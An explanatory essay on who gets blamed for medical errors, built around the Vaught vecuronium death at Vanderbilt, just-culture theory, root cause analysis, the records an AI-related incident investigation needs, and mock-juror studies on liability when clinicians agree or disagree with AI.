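On 26 December 2017 Charlene Murphey, aged 75, was recovering from a bleed in the brain at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. She needed a scan but was claustrophobic, so a doctor ordered Versed, a sedative. A nurse, RaDonda Vaught, went to fetch it from an electronic cabinet that dispenses the drugs a pharmacist has approved for each patient. She typed "VE" and found nothing, because the cabinet listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam. She then used the cabinet's override function, which lets a nurse take out a drug before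 a pharmacist has reviewed the order. She typed "VE" again and took the first drug on the list, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

Vaught was talking to a trainee at the time. The vial contained a powder that she had to mix with liquid, although Versed needs no mixing. She read the mixing instructions but not the drug's name, gave the injection and left. Technicians could see Murphey on a camera, but the picture was not sharp enough to show whether she was breathing. About half an hour after Vaught took the drug from the cabinet, a porter found Murphey unresponsive. She died the next day.

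Vaught never denied the mix-up, so the dispute was over how much of it was her fault. KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that prosecutors called the override reckless. A red box on the cabinet's screen had warned that overrides were for urgent orders, and the vial's cap read "Warning: Paralyzing Agent". One member of the state nursing board said Vaught had ignored "too many nursing flags", according to NewsChannel 5's *Board votes to revoke former Vanderbilt nurse's license for deadly error* (2021).

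The mistake was easy to make because typing two letters into the cabinet called up vecuronium, a paralysing drug, which Vanderbilt allowed nurses to take by override. Vaught told the nursing board that nurses used overrides every day, even to get a bag of fluids, because a new records system was causing delays. Another former Vanderbilt nurse, a prosecution witness, confirmed the delays and said that nurses could use overrides to get around them. But the hospital's medication safety officer testified that the hospital had fixed the cabinets' technical problems weeks before the death, according to a trial summary from the University of Florida (2022).

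Other causes were unrelated to the cabinet. Vanderbilt had not yet introduced barcode scanning in radiology, where a scan would probably have caught the error. Its written policies did not explain how to monitor a patient after giving a high-risk drug. Radiology's nurses had declined to give the sedative because the patient would need monitoring, but a nurse on the patient's unit told the technician that monitoring was not needed.

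After the error, the hospital told the medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes, did not make the legally required report to regulators, and fired Vaught. Its settlement with the family barred them from discussing the death in public. Regulators learned of the error months later from an anonymous tip.

A state investigator testified that the health department thought Vanderbilt carried a "heavy burden of responsibility". The department did not discipline the hospital, because its lawyer said discipline required gross negligence. It had also closed its case against Vaught, but it reopened hers, and in 2021 the nursing board revoked her licence. An appeals court has since upheld the revocation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tennessee court denies RaDonda Vaught's bid to reinstate nursing license*.

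In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult but acquitted her of the more serious charge of reckless homicide, as Patient Safety Solutions noted. The judge gave her three years' probation, after which the court would expunge the conviction.

Her lawyer called her a "disposable person" and said the state had made her a scapegoat to protect the hospital. She only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could have read the label. But the hospital controlled the override list, the scanners and the monitoring policy, and it only had to submit a plan of corrections to the federal government.

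### Slips, risky habits and recklessness

Many hospitals say they follow a "just culture", an approach that the American engineer and lawyer David Marx popularised in the early 2000s. Under it, a manager judges a mistake by how the person behaved, regardless of what happened to the patient.

A slip is something the person never meant to do, such as picking up the wrong vial. The manager should console her and fix whatever made the slip easy. A risky habit is a shortcut whose danger she has stopped noticing, such as skipping a barcode scan on a busy evening. The manager should coach her and find out why the shortcut was attractive. Recklessness means knowingly ignoring a serious danger without good reason, such as treating patients while drunk, and it deserves punishment.

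Choosing the first drug on the list looks like a slip. If nurses at Vanderbilt used overrides every day, the override was a habit that the hospital tolerated. Failing to read the name on the vial is harder to classify, because reading it is the most basic step in giving any medicine and several warnings should have prompted the nurse to do it.

Under Tennessee law, recklessness means knowing about a grave risk and disregarding it, while criminal negligence means failing to notice a grave risk that one ought to have noticed. By choosing negligent homicide, the jury in effect accepted that Vaught had not realised the danger, so it convicted her of a crime for conduct that a just culture would treat as a slip or a risky habit.

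Supporters of punishment point out that a driver who kills someone through gross inattention can also go to prison. A retired nurse quoted in KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted in Patient's Death Turns Fatal Drug Error Into a Cautionary Tale* wrote that such mistakes could never be justified. Murphey's son thought she would not have wanted Vaught to serve much time in jail, but her widower wanted the maximum sentence, according to The Daily Beast's *Nurse RaDonda Vaught spared jail over fatal drug error*.

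The main argument against prosecution is that it makes staff hide errors. ECRI's *Avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors* makes this argument and adds that criminal charges cannot deter mistakes, because nobody plans them. The point about deterrence is convincing for slips but less so for habits such as skipping a scan, since a nurse who fears punishment may well take the extra minute to scan. But she may also stop reporting the times she didn't scan and nothing happened, and a hospital needs those reports to fix its procedures. Vaught told the doctors about the vecuronium as soon as a colleague showed her the vial, while they were still treating Murphey.

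Matthew Garvey, a nursing consultant who trained with Vaught and went to law school because of her case, opposed her prosecution but told KFF Health News that he would have fired her and that the board should have acted at once. In 2024, Kentucky's legislature responded to the case by unanimously passing a law that protects health workers from prosecution over mistakes at work. The law makes an exception for gross negligence, so a determined prosecutor could still charge someone like Vaught.

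The two largest cabinet makers, Omnicell and BD, did more to protect future patients by updating their machines so that a nurse has to type more than two letters. The change helps prevent mistakes by tired nurses as well as careless ones.

### How a hospital investigates

An investigation usually starts with an incident report, which a staff member files in the hospital's reporting system, often before the end of the shift. Managers should then secure the evidence, including any device or vial, and tell the patient or family what happened. Investigators retrieve the electronic logs, build a timeline and interview the people involved. For a serious event, a group from several departments carries out a root cause analysis, which means asking why each thing went wrong until the answer is something the hospital can change.

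Asked about Murphey's death, those questions lead to several different people:

1. Why did she get the wrong drug? The nurse took the first match and did not read the label.
2. Why was a paralysing drug the first match? The cabinet searched by generic name and needed only two letters.
3. Why could the nurse take it without a pharmacist's review? The hospital had put it on the override list.
4. Why did no scanner catch it? The hospital had not yet introduced scanning in radiology.
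5. Why did nobody see that she had stopped breathing? The nurse left, and no policy told her how to monitor the patient.

An investigation that looks only at the nurse's mistake will recommend retraining or dismissing her. Vanderbilt went further after its own analysis, taking vecuronium off the override list and planning to bring barcode scanning to radiology. But in November 2018, almost a year after the death, a pharmacist showed federal inspectors that typing "RO" in the same cabinet brought up rocuronium, another paralysing drug, which nurses could still take by override. The pharmacist said staff need it in emergencies. That justifies keeping it available, but not letting a distracted nurse bring it up by typing two letters. The inspectors concluded that the hospital had not analysed all the causes thoroughly.

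The electronic log showed that the correct drug was available from 2:49 pm, that Vaught took out the vecuronium at 2:59 and that the emergency call came at 3:29. It did not show how much Murphey received. Nobody entered the injection in Murphey's medical record, and nobody secured the vial in time. Vaught said the injection wasn't entered because a manager had told her the new system would record it automatically. The log was also better evidence against the nurse than against the hospital, since it recorded her name with the override but not the name of whoever had put vecuronium on the list.

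Other hospitals seldom learn from these analyses. US federal law lets a hospital keep confidential a safety analysis that it prepares for a registered patient-safety organisation. The protection does not cover the medical record or other original records, which a patient's lawyer can still obtain. Confidentiality encourages staff to speak frankly, but it also lets a hospital find a fault in a product that other hospitals use and never tell them.

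### Which records an AI case needs

In the blood thinner case, an AI phone agent told a patient to stop her tablets, and she had a stroke. An investigator with only the signed summary would see only that a nurse had approved bad advice. To learn more, the investigator would need at least the following records.

| Record | What it would help to settle | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Software version, settings and instructions | Whether someone had changed how the agent answers questions about medicines | The maker, sometimes the hospital's IT department |
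| Input | What the patient said about her tablets and bruises | The maker or the hospital, if either kept the recording |
| Output as the nurse saw it | Whether the summary gave her any reason to open the transcript | The hospital, if it saved the original summary |
| Time allowed | How many calls she had to review, and how long she spent on this one | Her manager and the hospital's access logs |
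| Reason for approving or overriding | What she thought she was approving | Often only the nurse, unless the screen had a box for it |
| Tests and earlier complaints | Whether anyone already knew about the fault | The maker and the hospital's quality department |

The nurse holds almost none of this evidence, so if the hospital decides that she was careless, she has to ask the hospital and the maker for whatever might clear her. The hospital may also have to ask the maker for evidence. If the maker updates its software often and does not keep old versions, it may be impossible to reproduce the error a few months later, so the contract should say how long the maker must keep each version.

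A school needs much the same records to investigate a disputed mark, including the pupil's answer as the software read it. If the software misread the handwriting or a screenshot cut off half the answer, the mark may fit the text the software received but not what the pupil wrote. Schools rarely do anything like a root cause analysis, though. A teacher who corrects an AI's mark fixes it for one pupil, but unless the school collects such corrections, nobody is likely to notice the software making the same mistake in other classes.

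Records also have to be searchable. Unless the incident form asks about AI, staff would probably file the blood thinner case as a medication error, and they might do the same with a robot's lost delivery. There seems to be no published count of hospitals whose forms ask about AI. In *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review of AI in nursing, Alqaisi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) urge hospitals to set up monitoring for AI-related safety events, which suggests that many do not have it.

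Even reports about products known to contain AI often have too little detail to show whether the AI contributed to an error. In 2024 researchers at the American hospital group MedStar Health read 429 reports that the Food and Drug Administration had received about medical devices with AI. They judged that the AI might have played a part in about a quarter of the events, and they could not tell in another third.

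Even after an error is identified, it can be unclear who has to explain it. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a systematic review of hospital AI, mentions a study in which radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it was unclear who was responsible for 12 that went undetected.

*Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* describes a Shenzhen hospital's written rules on who is responsible for errors. Developers are liable for harm from proven design flaws, inadequate training data or faults they failed to fix after being told about them. The hospital is responsible for staff training and audit logs. If the AI and the clinician were both wrong, the hospital, the developer and independent experts review the case together.

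The Shenzhen rules are fairer than a signature that puts every error on the clinician, but they still make a clinician who overrides a correct AI recommendation liable for any resulting harm. Whether the recommendation was correct may become clear only afterwards, so a nurse like Adam Hart, who refused to give fluids after a sepsis alert, would take a personal risk each time he objected, while a colleague who followed a wrong alert could expect a shared review.

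### Whom people blame when AI is involved

Mock jurors also punish professionals for disagreeing with a machine that turns out to be right. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked American adults to judge a radiologist being sued over a missed finding, which was a brain bleed for 652 participants and a cancer for 682. Within each group, the researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the percentages who sided against the radiologist.

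| What the mock jurors read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In every version, the radiologist made the same mistake with the same result. When the AI had found the brain bleed, the share siding against the radiologist was almost 17 percentage points higher than in the version without AI. When the AI had also missed it, the share was slightly lower, but that difference could easily have been chance. Disclosing the AI's error rates helped the radiologist, though much less in the cancer case. Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people tend to think AI gets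 everything right until told otherwise.

The jurors may have been too lenient once they knew about the false alarms. If half of a tool's flags are right, a flagged patient has an even chance of a brain bleed, which is a very good reason to look again. The jurors seem to have taken the figure to mean only that the tool was unreliable.

A 2026 follow-up tested whether the order of work matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the study, in which 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who overlooked a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75 percent sided against the radiologist who read the scan once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's answer may therefore protect the professional in court as well as the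 judgement itself. But a second reading takes time, and AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether it would help when the AI misses the problem.

Baird points out that these reactions push radiologists to agree with the AI, which leads to unnecessary scans and tests for patients. An earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults had similar results. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that doctors who accept an AI's advice to use a nonstandard treatment are probably safer from a lawsuit than many assume.

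Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues ran two studies of how the public reacts when medical care injures a patient. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*, participants held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to pursue legal action, when AI had been involved than when only a human doctor had.

The second study compared three ways for doctors and AI to work together. The AI could do the main work with limited oversight from a doctor, produce something for the doctor to review, or provide input that the doctor combined with an independent assessment. The last arrangement made participants blame the hospital significantly less and made them less likely to complain. The business school does not report how large the differences were.

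Kim and colleagues suggest that hospitals present AI as part of a collaboration, which is sensible if the collaboration exists. But the participants reacted to a description, and a hospital could describe a nurse's hurried sign-off in the same words. Most of the nurse's work in this field resembles that sign-off, because she reviews a finished call or note without first making her own assessment.

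Health professionals tend to blame the clinician. In the Romanian survey *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, where respondents could name more than one party, 77.4 percent held the clinician responsible for a wrong diagnosis made with AI, compared with 49.5 percent for the developer and 28.3 percent for the institution. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38 percent of the junior doctors thought the clinician alone was responsible when a patient was harmed, and none thought the developer alone was.

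None of this predicts how a real jury would treat a nurse. A jury hears experts from both sides and debates the evidence, whereas these participants read a short description. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the plan for a Romanian study of AI in facial surgery, leaves legal liability out of its scenarios because a short story cannot supply the legal assumptions needed to judge it. The cases also concerned doctors. A radiologist decides what a scan shows, while a nurse who believes a sepsis alert can often do little more than call a doctor.

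The results suggest that the lawyer for a nurse who dismissed a correct alert from the Epic Sepsis Model should ask how many of the model's alerts were false alarms, so that the jury can be told. The hospital and the maker are more likely to have that figure than the nurse is.

Teachers will seldom face a jury, but principals or parents may judge them by the same reasoning. Suppose software flags a pupil as likely to drop out, his teacher, who knows him, disagrees, and he then drops out. The school has a record of the flag but probably not of the teacher's reasons. The teachers in Yin and colleagues' focus groups feared that principals would use such flags to judge them, and the mock-juror results give them some reason to. Nobody seems to have run the mock-juror experiment with parents.

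### When staff report a problem

Vaught filled in Vanderbilt's incident report on the afternoon of the error, and the hospital fired her about a week later. It had grounds to do so, but her colleagues could reasonably conclude that reporting the error had not helped her. She now gives talks to hospitals and safety professionals, and argues that health care needs systems in which people can make mistakes without killing someone.

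People who warn about an AI tool before it harms anyone may also be punished, if the allegations in one pending lawsuit are true. According to The Next Web, Traci Tamiko Eto says the Mayo Clinic fired her for raising concerns about its AI assistant, MAYA. She also alleges that the team behind MAYA deleted unflattering test results, exaggerated what the tool could do and pushed it forward without proper oversight. Mayo says it builds privacy, security and compliance into its AI work. No court has tested the claims, and the 67 percent error rate that Eto cites could come from an early version that never reached a patient.

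The alleged deletion would matter most to a nurse. Test results can show an investigator whether managers knew about a fault before they switched the tool on. Without them, the surviving evidence will be mostly about the person who used the tool. A hospital could guard against this by having someone outside the development team store every test result, and by letting staff send warnings to that person instead of the managers who chose the tool. It is unclear how many hospitals already do this, because researchers have not yet evaluated how hospitals put things right after an AI error.
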